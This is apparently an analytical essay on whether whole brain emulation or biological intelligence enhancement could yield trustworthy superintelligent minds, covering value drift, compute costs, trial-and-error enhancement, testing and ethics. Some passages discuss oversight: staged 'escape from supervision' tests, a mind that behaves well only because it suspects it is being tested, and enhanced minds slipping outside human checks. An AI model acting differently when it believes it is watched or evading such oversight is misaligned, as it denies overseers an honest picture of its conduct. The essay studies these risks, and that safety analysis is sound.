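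Brain damage can impair a person's judgement while sparing their intelligence. After surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, an accountant known as EVR still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt after a reckless business venture, and divorced twice. An American schoolteacher in his forties developed a sexual interest in children while a tumour was growing in roughly the same area of his brain. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and returned when the tumour grew back.

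Both men had extensive brain damage, so their cases are poor evidence about small errors. They do show that a brain can lose something important to a decent life and still reason well. The damage was also in the cortex, so a project could not protect a person's values just by taking extra care with the deep regions.

The memo also argues that update rules are more delicate than forward dynamics, because people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences affect learning and emotion. The comparison is uneven, since being able to speak is a much lower standard than having the same personality. EVR, for example, could still speak perfectly well after his personality changed.

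The memo's COMT example is also weak evidence that a tiny molecular change alters a mind. COMT is an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and people carry versions of it that differ in a single amino acid. According to the memo, this difference "measurably affects cognitive style". Early studies did link the versions to memory and attention, but in later meta-analyses the differences were close to zero on most cognitive tests.

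People with unusual enzymes are a poor guide to how copying errors would affect an emulation's values. Such a person has had the enzyme since conception, and the brain has developed around it. An emulation would acquire its errors all at once, in an adult brain that had adjusted to the correct biochemical parameters. Drugs are a better comparison because they can also suddenly alter an adult brain, and their effects on character are better established.

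### Whether an emulation is all or nothing

In an older LessWrong discussion, one participant defended emulation as relatively "all-or-nothing". People who design an AI from scratch can make it more capable while neglecting its motives, and competition will tempt them to. An emulation gets its abilities and its motives from the same brain, so if it works at all, its motives should be fairly close to those its builders wanted. The participant accepted that a rushed project might produce something like brain damage, but expected this to be less serious than a badly designed AI.

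The argument that a working emulation would keep the person's values would be right if copying were the only way to get a working program. An engineer who copies a watch without understanding it will normally end up with a watch that either keeps time as the original did or doesn't run. The argument is weaker if builders can replace missing parts with parts that merely work, because the emulation can then run well but differ from the original. The argument also assumes that few faults affect character without affecting competence, but patients on dopamine agonists are a counterexample.

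Benson-Tilsen thinks it very unlikely that being humane and being effective are so tightly connected that a project must either fail or produce something basically human. He allows that a single abnormality might not be enough to make an emulation do more harm than good. But he worries that because builders start with nothing and have to get a great many features right, a wide range of programs would be useful but not yet humane.

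How closely an emulation must match the original person's values depends on what it is being compared with. An emulation that kept a person's memories, friendships and conscience but gained a taste for gambling would be far closer to human values than an AI whose designers got its goals badly wrong. The all-or-nothing argument is fairly convincing for that comparison. It is much less useful for comparing an emulation with a living person whose intelligence doctors have raised, because that person starts with a complete brain.

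The memo's author doubts even that an emulation would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers can already inspect the inner workings of language models much more easily than those of a brain, he writes, and by the time anyone can build an emulation, they will have put far more effort into designing and testing AI systems. Like 80,000 Hours, he also worries about how an emulation's strange circumstances would affect human motives. Whether AI would be more trustworthy depends on how well AI safety research goes, which is what people who favour emulation are most pessimistic about.

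Another suggestion from the LessWrong discussion was to upload a thousand people with different professions, so that the decent majority could restrain any who became dangerous. This would work well against individual bad character. If each upload independently had a 10% chance of going wrong, about 900 good ones would almost certainly remain to restrain the rest. But the memo's author expects most differences between people to lie in their wiring, so builders could probably use much the same update rules for everyone. A mistake in those rules would affect all thousand uploads, so a 10% chance of a mistake would mean a 10% chance that they all drifted in the same direction, with no decent majority to restrain them.

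### How the other methods could affect values

A child born through germline engineering is a new person with no earlier values to drift from. The equivalent worry is that people chosen for intelligence might differ on average in temperament or mental health. Genetic correlations, which run from −1 to 1, measure how far the variants that raise one trait also tend to raise another. For intelligence, large studies have found correlations of very roughly −0.2 with schizophrenia, −0.35 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and +0.2 with autism. The correlation with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, is weak and negative. Choosing variants for higher intelligence should therefore reduce some psychiatric risks slightly and increase others.

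For two traits that are about equally heritable, the expected side effect is simple to estimate:

change in the second trait ≈ genetic correlation × change in intelligence

with both changes in standard deviations. Raising intelligence by one SD would raise the underlying tendency towards autism by about 0.2 SD. If 1% of people had the condition to begin with, and the condition appears in anyone whose tendency passes a fixed threshold, the share would rise to about 1.7%. Raising intelligence by seven SDs, as Benson-Tilsen hopes to do, would raise the tendency by 1.4 SDs and the share to about 18%.

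The second figure extends a straight line far beyond any population that geneticists have studied, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Some of the correlation may also come from who marries whom rather than from genes that affect both traits. An autistic person's values are also no worse than anyone else's. Still, the calculation suggests that modest embryo selection would change temperament very little, while a seven-SD programme could change it a good deal if nobody corrected for the side effects.

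Geneticists could make that correction by choosing variants that raise intelligence without raising psychiatric risks. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen suggests giving the child a genetic disposition to be "exceptionally healthy and sane". How well this would work depends on the quality of the polygenic scores for those traits, and no such score exists for wisdom or decency. Still, the child would have all the normal human drives and would learn from parents and friends how to handle them.

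Methods that alter an adult's brain could change the values that person already holds. Gene editing in adults would carry the same genetic side effects as embryo editing, though probably in a weaker form because many of the genes have already had their effect. Signalling molecules seem more worrying. Dopamine agonists already show that a drug meant for one function can affect another that relies on the same receptors, and a treatment that restored a childlike capacity to learn in adults might also make their loyalties easier to change.

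Implants for raising intelligence would probably connect areas of cortex rather than reach the deep areas that surgeons stimulate to treat Parkinson's disease. That should lower the risk, although EVR's case is a reason not to assume that the cortex is safe. If two people's brains were linked, each person's wishes might influence the other's, and neither could easily tell where a new wish had come from. Transplanted neurons would have no history, and might either adopt the surrounding brain's habits or disrupt those habits.

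In all these cases, the patient would still have a working body, a hypothalamus that nobody had to model, and family members who had known them for years and might notice a change. Doctors can also lower a dose or switch off a stimulator. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that about 45% of patients reported at least one impulsive behaviour. Most of these behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still on them, which is some evidence that stopping the drug helps. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't prove that stopping cured anyone.

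## Making an emulation more intelligent than its original

A gene edit or implant that worked would raise a person's intelligence in one step. Emulation takes two steps, copying the brain and then improving the copy, because a faithful copy is only as intelligent as the person scanned. An emulation whose values survived the scan could still lose them during the second step.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists reasons a program is easier to improve than a brain. Engineers could inspect every internal state, run the same thought twice, change one component and compare the results, or split one running mind into several. They would still have to discover which changes make a mind more intelligent, whereas geneticists can look up which variants intelligent people tend to carry without knowing why those variants help.

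### Speed, copies and extra neurons

Running the emulation faster doesn't change its brain, so it would still think like the original. At five times human speed, it would do five years of thinking in one year, but it would save little time on work that has to wait for the outside world, such as growing cells.

Copying an emulation also leaves each brain unchanged. Ten copies at a tenth of the speed cost about as much to run as one at full speed, so an owner could trade one for the other. Ten copies of one physicist would share her training and blind spots, but they could divide a problem between them. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could be far more capable than any of its members.

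Adding neurons is the mildest method that changes the mind itself. A skull doesn't limit the size of an emulated cortex, but someone has to decide where the new neurons go and what they connect to. In a living brain, development determines this. An emulation would need accurate rules for growing and removing connections, which are among the slowest and least understood of the update rules. Size alone may not help much. Among people, brain volume and intelligence correlate at only about 0.2 to 0.3, so a brain one standard deviation larger than average goes with an IQ three to five points higher on average. Nobody has data on brains far outside the human range.

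### What it would cost to run one

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. The calculation starts from a fairly realistic model of the neuron, which needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second to run a human brain at normal speed. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ such operations a second, which gives a first estimate of roughly 200,000 chips.

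Most of that work is unnecessary, because a simple program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives cuts the total work by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory then becomes the limit. Storing the current state of 170 trillion synapses takes several petabytes, and one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

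At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The central figure also assumes that engineers save memory, and therefore money, by deleting many of the weakest synapses, which would remove parts of the person. Nobody has validated these deletions for a detailed brain simulation. Without them, the cost would be about $80,000 an hour.

The same computation also limits the emulation's speed. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish one step before any chip starts the next. With 20,000 chips, each has 4.3 million neurons to update, which takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, a step can last at most 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The Fudan simulation, which used much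 simpler neurons, ran at about 1/120 of normal speed.

These figures make the older pictures of emulation less plausible. Shulman asked Hanson about a million emulations running a thousand times faster than people, which would live through a year in less than nine hours. At five times human speed, a year would take about ten weeks. Courts and governments would find that uncomfortable, but they could follow what was happening.

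Several things could change the estimate:

- An owner could buy more speed. Ten times as many chips would cost $400,000 an hour and cut the arithmetic to about one microsecond a step. Communication would then set the limit, somewhere below 100 times human speed, because at that speed a step lasts only about as long as one message's round trip across the network.
- Chips newer than the H100 hold more memory, so an emulation would need fewer of them. Each would have more neurons to update, though, so the emulation would run no faster unless the processors also improved.
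- A neural network trained to imitate the emulation might be far cheaper. The memo cites Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain's cognitive work needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly a thousandth of what the detailed simulation uses. If memory fell by the same factor, 20 chips would be enough, at $40 an hour.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour by the memo's figures, so the last of these changes would restore much of the older view. Five times human speed is a reasonable estimate for the first emulations but a poor one for those that come 20 years later, which the older writers mostly had in mind.

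### Improvement by trial and error

A writer on LessWrong who thinks emulation is probably safer than designed AI has described how an emulation could still become a dangerous superintelligence. Its owners, or the emulation itself, would make many copies, alter each one slightly, test them, keep the best and repeat the process. This evolutionary algorithm works even if nobody understands why a change helped.

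Most of the altered copies would be less intelligent than the original, because a random change to a working brain usually does damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average copy is one SD less intelligent than the original and that the copies differ from one another as much as people do. About 84% would then be less intelligent than the original. But the best of 100 would typically be 2.5 SDs above the average copy, and so 1.5 SDs above the original.

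At the memo's prices, such trials would be expensive but possible. If each variant needed a month of its own time to show what it could do, a test would take six days at five times human speed. Testing a hundred variants at once would require two million chips and cost about $580 million. Twelve such rounds would take ten weeks and cost about $7 billion. At a thousand times human speed, the twelve rounds would take less than nine hours.

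The variant chosen is the one that scores highest on an intelligence test, and such tests don't measure much of what people care about. One reader of the LessWrong post worried that a project could raise someone's raw ability without making them any more reflective. The writer replied that extra intelligence would at least not reduce rationality. That is plausible for a treatment that changes only intelligence, but a random alteration to a brain can change several things at once.

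The writer's main concern is that the emulation's values could change. Because brains are poorly understood, selecting hard for intelligence will probably shift other traits unintentionally. As with embryos, the size of the shift can be estimated by multiplying the trait's correlation with intelligence by the amount of selection.

Suppose that, among the variants, concern for strangers has a correlation of −0.1 with intelligence. Each standard deviation of intelligence gained through selection would then lower concern for strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation.

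| Selection for intelligence | Shift in concern for strangers | Where someone who started at the average would end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | −0.1 SD | Above 46% of people |
| 3.3 SD | −0.33 SD | Above 37% |
| 7 SD | −0.7 SD | Above 24% |
| 30 SD | −3 SD | Above about 0.1% |

The figure of 3.3 SDs comes from Benson-Tilsen's overview. Existing polygenic scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so he calculates that a genome 10 SDs above average on the score would raise IQ by more than 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points. His eventual goal is 7 SDs. The figure of 30 SDs is the total from twelve rounds of choosing the best of 100 variants, if the test were perfect and the spread among variants never narrowed. The gain in intelligence would be smaller, about 18 SDs in the invented case above, because each round also starts with some damage.

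The drift per SD is the same in every row, so an emulation that goes through more selection than an embryo can end up much further from where it began, even if it is no more fragile.

Geneticists can estimate many correlations from hundreds of thousands of living people before any child is conceived, but variants of an emulation would have to be made before anyone could study them. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.1 from zero would take about 400 variants, which would cost $2.3 billion on the assumptions above. The result might not hold in the next round, which would start from a different brain. The study would also need a test of concern for strangers that a clever variant could not fake.

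An accurate test of how caring each variant is would nearly eliminate the problem. If the correlation between intelligence and caring is −0.1, engineers who chose variants that were more intelligent but no less caring would give up only about 0.5% of the gain in intelligence. A weak correlation is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody has measured it. Germline engineering has only part of this advantage, since there is no polygenic score for decency either.

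For any particular trait, the correlation could just as easily be zero or positive as negative. But people value dozens of traits, and it would be lucky if none of them changed for the worse.

The LessWrong writer expects designed AI to lead either to a superb outcome or to extinction. A modified emulation could more easily lead to something in between, since it would start with human values and lose only some of them. The writer also thinks a modified emulation is slightly more likely than designed AI to produce something worse than extinction, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

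The memo's author is more pessimistic about the whole approach. Small chemical changes can alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. He thinks its effects would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose structure the developers had chosen. Everyone would also have to hold off on improving ordinary AI systems in the meantime, although those would be more capable and easier to improve.

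### Who would volunteer first

The first scans will destroy the brain and some will fail, so the LessWrong writer expects the first emulations to come from people with an unusual tolerance for risk. Enhancing an emulation by trial and error also produces hundreds of damaged copies. If emulations are conscious, each copy is an injured person whom somebody eventually switches off. An emulation that found this horrifying would refuse to run the trials on itself, so the process favours people who don't. Both effects tend to exclude people who would take caution and stable goals seriously.

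The first effect may be weaker than it looks. Someone who is already dying risks little by agreeing to a scan, so agreeing is not a sign of recklessness. A reader suggested scanning brains that cryonics companies had already frozen after death, although it is doubtful whether frozen tissue keeps enough detail. The writer also points to a smaller effect in the opposite direction, since people enthusiastic about uploading today often worry about AI safety too.

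The second effect is harder to avoid because it concerns whoever runs the trials. A careful project could scan only cautious people, but if they then declined to create broken copies of themselves, the project would have to give up trial and error or find someone less troubled by making such copies.

### Slow rounds, stopping early and central control

One proposal is to leave long intervals between rounds of improvement, so that each improved version has time to study the procedure and find ways to reduce further drift in its values. The hope is that the emulation becomes good enough at protecting its values before it has lost many of them.

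This hope can be put into the toy example. Suppose the drift per SD starts at 0.1 and shrinks as the emulation gets more intelligent, falling to 37% of its starting value over every *c* SDs. After *x* SDs of selection,

total drift = 0.1 × *c* × (1 − *e*^(−*x*/*c*))

If *c* is 5, the total drift never exceeds 0.5 SD, however long the process continues. If *c* is 50, the drift after 30 SDs is about 2.3 SDs, not much better than with no safeguard. Nobody has any idea what *c* would be. The safeguard also depends on the altered mind noticing the drift and wanting to reverse it, and a mind that has come to care a little less about strangers has less reason to reverse that change. Unaltered copies could act as judges, but they might not understand what their more intelligent successor was doing.

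An emulation running faster than a human brain could experience long intervals in little calendar time. Twelve rounds with a year of reflection in each would take about two and a half calendar years at five times human speed, and under five days at a thousand times. Unaltered emulations running at the same speed could supervise the work much better than biological people could.

Another safeguard is to stop after a small gain and ask the slightly enhanced emulations to work on designing a safe AI. Salamon similarly argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, that emulation is not a stable resting point but may help people build safe AI. In the toy example, two rounds total 5 SDs of selection and lower concern for strangers by half an SD. Stopping there makes sense only if designing a safe AI has become easier than continuing the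 trials safely. The people in charge would also have to resist running a third round, even if they expected it to make the emulations better at the job.

Both safeguards fail if a rival skips them. The writer therefore prefers strict regulation of emulation, or a monopoly, to a technology that anyone can use. A regulator would have a good chance of noticing violations with the first emulations, because two million chips are hard to hide. If later emulations needed only 20 chips each, 100 variants would fit on 2,000 chips, and thousands of organisations could run the trials unnoticed. A monopoly would give one group control of the only enhanced minds, and the writer concedes that people who fear bad actors more than accidents will probably reject it.

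### Power and isolation

An emulation could avoid every kind of drift described so far and still go wrong because of its situation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes even a true human emulation as under "immense pressure" in circumstances no human has experienced. Benson-Tilsen offers no evidence about how people respond to such power. Historical evidence is hard to apply because most absolute rulers seized or inherited power, whereas a project could choose someone for their good character.

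But people behave well because of outside checks as well as good character. Friends object, employees resign, voters choose someone else, and courts impose penalties. An emulation that could outthink everyone around it would face fewer of these checks, and might stop hearing honest criticism long before it did anything terrible.

Isolation would make this worse. Long solitary confinement harms many prisoners' mental health, and a single emulation running at five times human speed would have nobody to talk to at its own pace. It could slow down for conversations and lose its speed advantage, or stay fast and live through ten years while its children aged two. Other emulations could keep it company, and people have lived in small groups for most of their history. But at the memo's prices, a group of 25 would need half a million chips and cost a million dollars an hour, so a project short of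 money would be tempted to run one emulation alone.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that even the nicest person could destroy humanity by accident after becoming superintelligent and running for millions of subjective years. For example, a physics experiment might go wrong, or the emulation might sincerely conclude that everyone belonged in a hive mind. Another commenter replied that a more intelligent mind should also be better at foreseeing its mistakes. The first commenter answered that people remain fallible no matter how intelligent they are.

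Much depends on how many years of thought are involved. If the chance of a catastrophic mistake is *r* in each subjective year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

If *r* is one in 10,000, a catastrophe is practically certain over a million subjective years, but an emulation running at five times human speed would take 200,000 calendar years to live that long. In one decade, it would live 50 subjective years and have about a 0.5% chance of making a catastrophic mistake. A thousand copies, each with the same power and making mistakes independently, would live a combined 50,000 subjective years in that decade, and the chance of at least one such mistake would exceed 99%. The memo's limit on speed therefore addresses the risk from one very fast mind much better than the risk from many copies.

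In the same discussion, a participant proposed uploading many people with different values and temperaments and enhancing them all slowly, so that nobody got far ahead of the others. The emulations would have company and could restrain one another to some extent. But this would be difficult to arrange. If everyone receives the same modifications, they may all drift in the same direction, as they would with a shared error in the update rules. If they receive different ones, some modifications will work better than others, and the people who benefit most will have to wait for the rest. Biological humans could not easily force minds more intelligent than their own to wait, so the emulations would have to enforce this on one another.

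### Limits on an enhanced human

A person seven SDs above the mean could also become very influential, and could become arrogant or lonely. But they would have only one body, one stream of attention and a brain that has to fit inside a skull. If they found a better way of thinking, they would have to teach it to other people, who might not manage to learn it. They would need colleagues for any large project, and they would die after some decades.

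Further genetic enhancement would usually mean having children. At 3.3 SDs a generation, a gain of 30 SDs would take nine generations, or more than 200 years, if useful genetic variants didn't run out first. Parents and doctors would see how each generation turned out before they chose genes for the next.

Laboratories could shorten this by selecting repeatedly among cells before growing a child. Benson-Tilsen thinks one such method could select for more than 10 SDs on the polygenic score within a few months, for very roughly $100,000, if researchers learn to make cells divide in the necessary way in culture. But the scores are based on data from ordinary people, and they become less reliable for genomes unlike anyone's alive today. He stops at seven SDs because changing how humans are created carries many risks, and he sees no need to take more of them. A child selected beyond that limit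 would still take about 20 years to become an adult.

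## How each method could be tested

Before anyone relies on a mind that engineers or doctors have changed, they need evidence that it is intelligent, that it is sane, and that it still cares about what the original person cared about. A child from an edited embryo has no original, so the last test for her is whether she grows up to be a decent person. An afternoon of IQ testing is mostly enough to establish intelligence. Testing sanity and values takes months, because slow faults in learning need time to appear. It also requires unfamiliar situations, because an enhanced person will face choices that never came up in their earlier life.

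The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* grades a model's behaviour on four scales: how complex it is, how much of a personality it includes, whether it stays accurate in new kinds of situation, and whether learning works over seconds, days or years. An emulation that people meant to trust with power would need to score near the top of all four. According to the report, the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, although the first shared benchmarks for predicting neural activity now exist.

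### Comparing the program with recordings

The most direct test is to run the model and check whether its neurons behave like those in recordings that the builders set aside while making it. A living brain never does exactly the same thing twice, so the builders have to compare statistics. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists many of these, including how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced, and how closely one neuron's firing follows another's. Such tests can expose definite mistakes. For example, if a model advances time in steps that are too long, its neurons start to fire in unison, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

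Different circuits can produce identical activity, so an emulation can match the recorded activity of a brain while working differently inside. Zanichelli and colleagues put the length of these recordings at minutes to hours even in small animals, which is too short to check how a person changes over a month. And if the statistics of the emulation's activity differ slightly from the brain's, nobody can yet tell whether the difference has no psychological effect or means, for example, that the emulation no longer cares about its brother.

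Testing one component at a time takes fewer resources, but Benson-Tilsen asks in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* what the builders would compare each component against. They could use a more detailed model. Engineers often model a neuron as thousands of small compartments, then merge compartments to save computing power. They can measure how much the simplified cell differs from the detailed one, but Linssen and Koene say there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough.

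*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats whether a simplified model behaves like the detailed simulation it came from as a separate question from whether it reproduces measurements of real brains. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, because the simulation contains its makers' assumptions and the measurements cover only part of the brain. For fast electrical responses, builders have both detailed simulations and brain measurements to test against. For the update rules, they have neither a detailed simulation they can trust nor recordings of the same synapses over weeks, so component tests are weakest for the part most likely to change a person's values.

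### Animals

Builders can put an emulated animal in a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the real animal's. The worm and fly models have passed simple tests of this kind, but only for behaviour that lasts seconds and is shared by the whole species. A mouse would allow a much better test. Researchers could teach it a maze over several weeks, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation remembered that maze and not the one its littermate had learned. They could then teach the emulation a new maze and compare its progress with that of living mice.

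The mouse test would exercise the scanning, the neuron models and the update rules together, so a project that skipped it would be reckless. It could also show whether some drives, such as fear or a mother's response to her pups, had survived. But it could not show whether the method preserves a person's values, because mice don't make promises or hold political opinions, and they can't be asked what they would do with a thousand copies of themselves. Monkeys would be a closer match to humans, but they share most of these limits.

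### Test batteries and interviews

To test an emulation of a person, Linssen and Koene propose a large battery of standard psychological tests covering memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding, along with the person's professional skills and private memories. The emulation should reproduce the person's strengths and weaknesses, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

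They also point out that being uploaded would itself change a person's needs and goals, as losing one's body might. They therefore suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, before the emulation has had time to react. That is sensible for finding errors in the scan, but it is too early to reveal a faulty learning rule. The effects of a faulty rule might be obvious six months later, but the builders would struggle to distinguish them from the effects of six months of living as an emulation.

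Relatives and old friends could interview the emulation. They know things about the original person that questionnaires don't cover, such as what makes her laugh and how she reacts when she is losing an argument. But they may badly want the upload to have worked, especially if the scan killed her, and this could bias their judgement. To test that judgement, researchers could have them talk over the same video link to the living person before the scan, and to a chatbot trained on her letters. If they often accepted the chatbot as her, their approval of the emulation would be weak evidence that the upload had worked.

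Even excellent judges would see only what came up in conversation. Families often take months to notice that a patient on dopamine drugs has started gambling, because the patient hides it. Friends also haven't seen how the original would behave with far more power than anyone around her, so they would have nothing to compare the emulation's behavior with in that situation.

### What a long trial would cost

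The remaining test is to run the emulation for a long time and observe it. At $40,000 an hour, a year of experience at human speed costs about $350 million. At five times human speed, the same year takes 73 days and costs about $70 million.

The lower figure is a little misleading, because the emulation would have to spend part of the year with ordinary people, running at their speed instead of five times faster. If it ran at human speed for a tenth of its experienced year and at the faster rate for the rest, the year would take 102 calendar days and cost about $98 million.

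One good year shows little about how often the method fails. If each trial independently has a chance *p* of serious failure, the chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, testers need enough trials that such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time if *p* were 1%:

0.99^*n* < 0.05, so *n* is about 300

| Clean trials in a row | Failure rates they rule out, with 95% confidence | Cost at $70 million each |
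|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% | $700 million |
| 30 | Above 10% | $2.1 billion |
| 300 | Above 1% | $21 billion |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | $210 billion |

Running 300 trials one after another would take 60 years, and running them all at once would take six million chips, 15% of the 40 million that may exist by the end of 2026. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 470. A failure rate of 1% a year is also not very low for a mind that might run as thousands of copies.

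The cheapest way to get 300 trials is to scan one person and copy the result, but then the trials aren't independent. If the scan missed something or the update rules are wrong, every copy has the same fault. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the outcomes of *n* trials have a correlation *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. With a correlation of only 0.1, 300 copies are worth about ten, which takes the testers back to the top row of the table. Three hundred copies can still show a good deal about that one emulation in the situations the testers thought of. They can't show that the method will work for the next person. For that, the project would need to scan many different people, destroying each brain, and even then most of the emulations would probably share the same update rules.

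Testers would also need to define "serious failure". Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue that emulations would be as prone to mental disorder as human brains are. About one American adult in twelve has an episode of major depression in a given year, so 300 perfect copies of 300 ordinary people would include about 25 such cases. Testers who counted every illness as a failure would reject a method that copied brains perfectly. They would need to compare the emulations with a similar group of living people instead, which usually takes more trials than checking that no failures occur.

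### Where emulation is easier to test

Emulation also has several advantages for testing over every biological method. Schons claims in Asimov Press that only brain emulations combine the realism of a nervous system with the freedom to manipulate a computer model.

Engineers can save the emulation's state before a test and restore it afterwards, so it never learns what the tests are. They could offer it a bribe a thousand times, with slightly different details, and it would remember none of the earlier offers. They also control everything it sees and hears, so they could stage the most important situation, in which it appears to have escaped all supervision, without giving it any power. An emulation that knows what it is might suspect that every such opportunity is staged and behave well for that reason. But a living person would be at least as hard to fool, and would remember the attempt.

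Researchers can repeat a run of an emulation exactly if they fix the random numbers and the order in which thousands of chips do their arithmetic. If the emulation says something alarming, they can return to the moment before and look for the cause. Doctors can't replay events in this way to find out why, for example, a patient started gambling.

Comparing variants side by side is probably the most valuable of these advantages. Researchers usually need about 1,600 people in each of two groups to detect an average difference of a tenth of an SD, because people vary so much. Two copies from the same saved state start out identical, so any difference between them must come from what the engineers changed. But the difference may not be interesting, because a brain is probably so sensitive that even a trivial change would make two runs diverge, as happens in weather models. The engineers would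 therefore have to run each variant many times, though far fewer than 1,600 runs might be enough.

Researchers can also read every variable in an emulation. They could record all its neurons at once, or silence any group of them and observe the effect, which neuroscientists would like to be able to do in a living brain.

This last advantage is easy to overrate, because engineers could know the strength of each of 170 trillion synapses without knowing which of them make the person honest. Linssen and Koene say that researchers generally cannot decode what a pattern of spikes means. They also expect that decoding tools would make an emulation's memories and mental states much easier to read than those of a living brain, so much so that they worry about the emulation's privacy. Access should therefore help researchers understand an emulation eventually, but a project could have complete access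 for years before it understood much.

All these techniques compare variants of the emulation with each other. They can show that variant A is more forgiving than variant B, but not which is closer to the original. For that, the engineers need evidence about the original, and after a destructive scan they have only what was recorded beforehand.

### Testing an edited genome

Geneticists have a kind of evidence that emulation lacks. Billions of people already carry different combinations of the relevant variants, so researchers can study how they fare over whole lives, including in friendships, jobs and positions of power, without creating anyone. Studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence, and the same methods can check whether the variants are also associated with psychosis or early death.

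This evidence is close to decisive that children born through ordinary embryo selection would be sane. The parents could have had the same child without selection, so the child falls within a range of human variation that is already very familiar. The remaining doubts are about how much selection helps and whether it has modest side effects.

The higher the target level of intelligence, the less evidence is available. If intelligence follows a normal distribution, a sample of 200,000 people includes about six who are more than four SDs above the mean, and probably none above five. There is only about a one in a hundred chance that anyone now alive is seven SDs above it. A seven-SD genome would combine variants that are each common and well studied, but nobody has ever had so many of them together. Only testing children born with such genomes could show whether the variants' effects still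 add up at that level.

Testing germline engineering would take a long time. Problems with a cell's epigenomic state might appear in the womb or in infancy, and researchers can look for those first in mice or monkeys, by checking whether an engineered cell grows into a healthy body. Schizophrenia usually begins in the late teens or the twenties, and character takes at least as long to judge. If clinics raised the target for intelligence in three steps and waited 25 years after each to see the adults, the process would last 75 years. If they didn't wait, a fault that appeared at age 20 would already affect everyone born through the method in the meantime.

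These children would provide much better statistical evidence than copies would. Each has different parents, a different genome and a different upbringing, so 300 healthy adults would be fairly close to 300 independent trials. An error in the laboratory's procedure could still affect them all.

### Trials in adults

Researchers can test implants and adult gene editing in the stages that regulators already require for medical treatments. They treat a handful of patients, wait, and move on to larger groups if no serious harm appears.

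One recent example is COMMAND, a trial of a brain interface made by Synchron. Doctors gave the device to six people with severe paralysis, threading it through a blood vessel to a spot beside the brain area that controls movement. There was no comparison group. The trial mainly tested whether the device would cause death or a lasting increase in disability within a year. In 2024, the company reported that it had caused neither in any of the six people.

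By the same arithmetic, six clean results rule out only failure rates above about 39%. Early medical trials are therefore no stronger statistically than a few trials of an emulation, but they are much easier to enlarge. A trial with 300 patients, all different people, is ordinary in medicine.

These trials also start from a stronger position because the patient already has a working mind. They have to look for damage rather than establish everything from scratch, and the patient can say whether she feels different.

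The COMMAND trial tested whether paralysed people could safely use a device to control a computer. A trial of intelligence enhancement would need healthy volunteers, who have less to gain and more to lose, and would need to track their judgement and relationships for years. Ethics committees might well refuse to approve it. If they approved it, researchers would have to make slow comparisons between people who differ in many ways. They could not save a participant's brain state and rerun the experiment from it.

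### The emulations that fail

A test emulation might be conscious, and many of the early ones would go wrong. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) examines what developers would owe them. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says there will be no easy way to prove whether software can suffer, although asking a human emulation whether it is conscious or in pain would start to provide evidence. He therefore proposes, according to BioEdge, that people assume an emulation could have all the mental properties of the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly.

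Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give animal emulations virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain. That would be humane, but pain and fear are among the drives that a project most needs to copy correctly, and a mouse emulation without them couldn't show that the method copies them correctly.

Human emulations raise harder problems. Sandberg expects that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. Switching them off might be wrong, and he is unsure whether storing them and trying again would be acceptable. Running one for forty years at human speed would cost $14 billion at the early price, so a project would be under great pressure to decide that storage was acceptable. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues the field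 has to face.

The speed of an emulation may also be an ethical question. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's ideas raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary society. If it does, the $70 million year is not an option, and each trial costs $350 million.

The methods that make emulations easy to test also raise these questions most often. Every time engineers restore a saved state, they end a copy that has lived since that state was saved. Sandberg suggests that losing an hour this way may be a "partial death", much less bad than an ordinary one. Losing a year is harder to dismiss. After 300 successful trials, there would be 300 people, each with a year of their own memories and a good claim to go on living. Sandberg also leaves open whether an emulation should be allowed to volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if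 a backup will replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid this.

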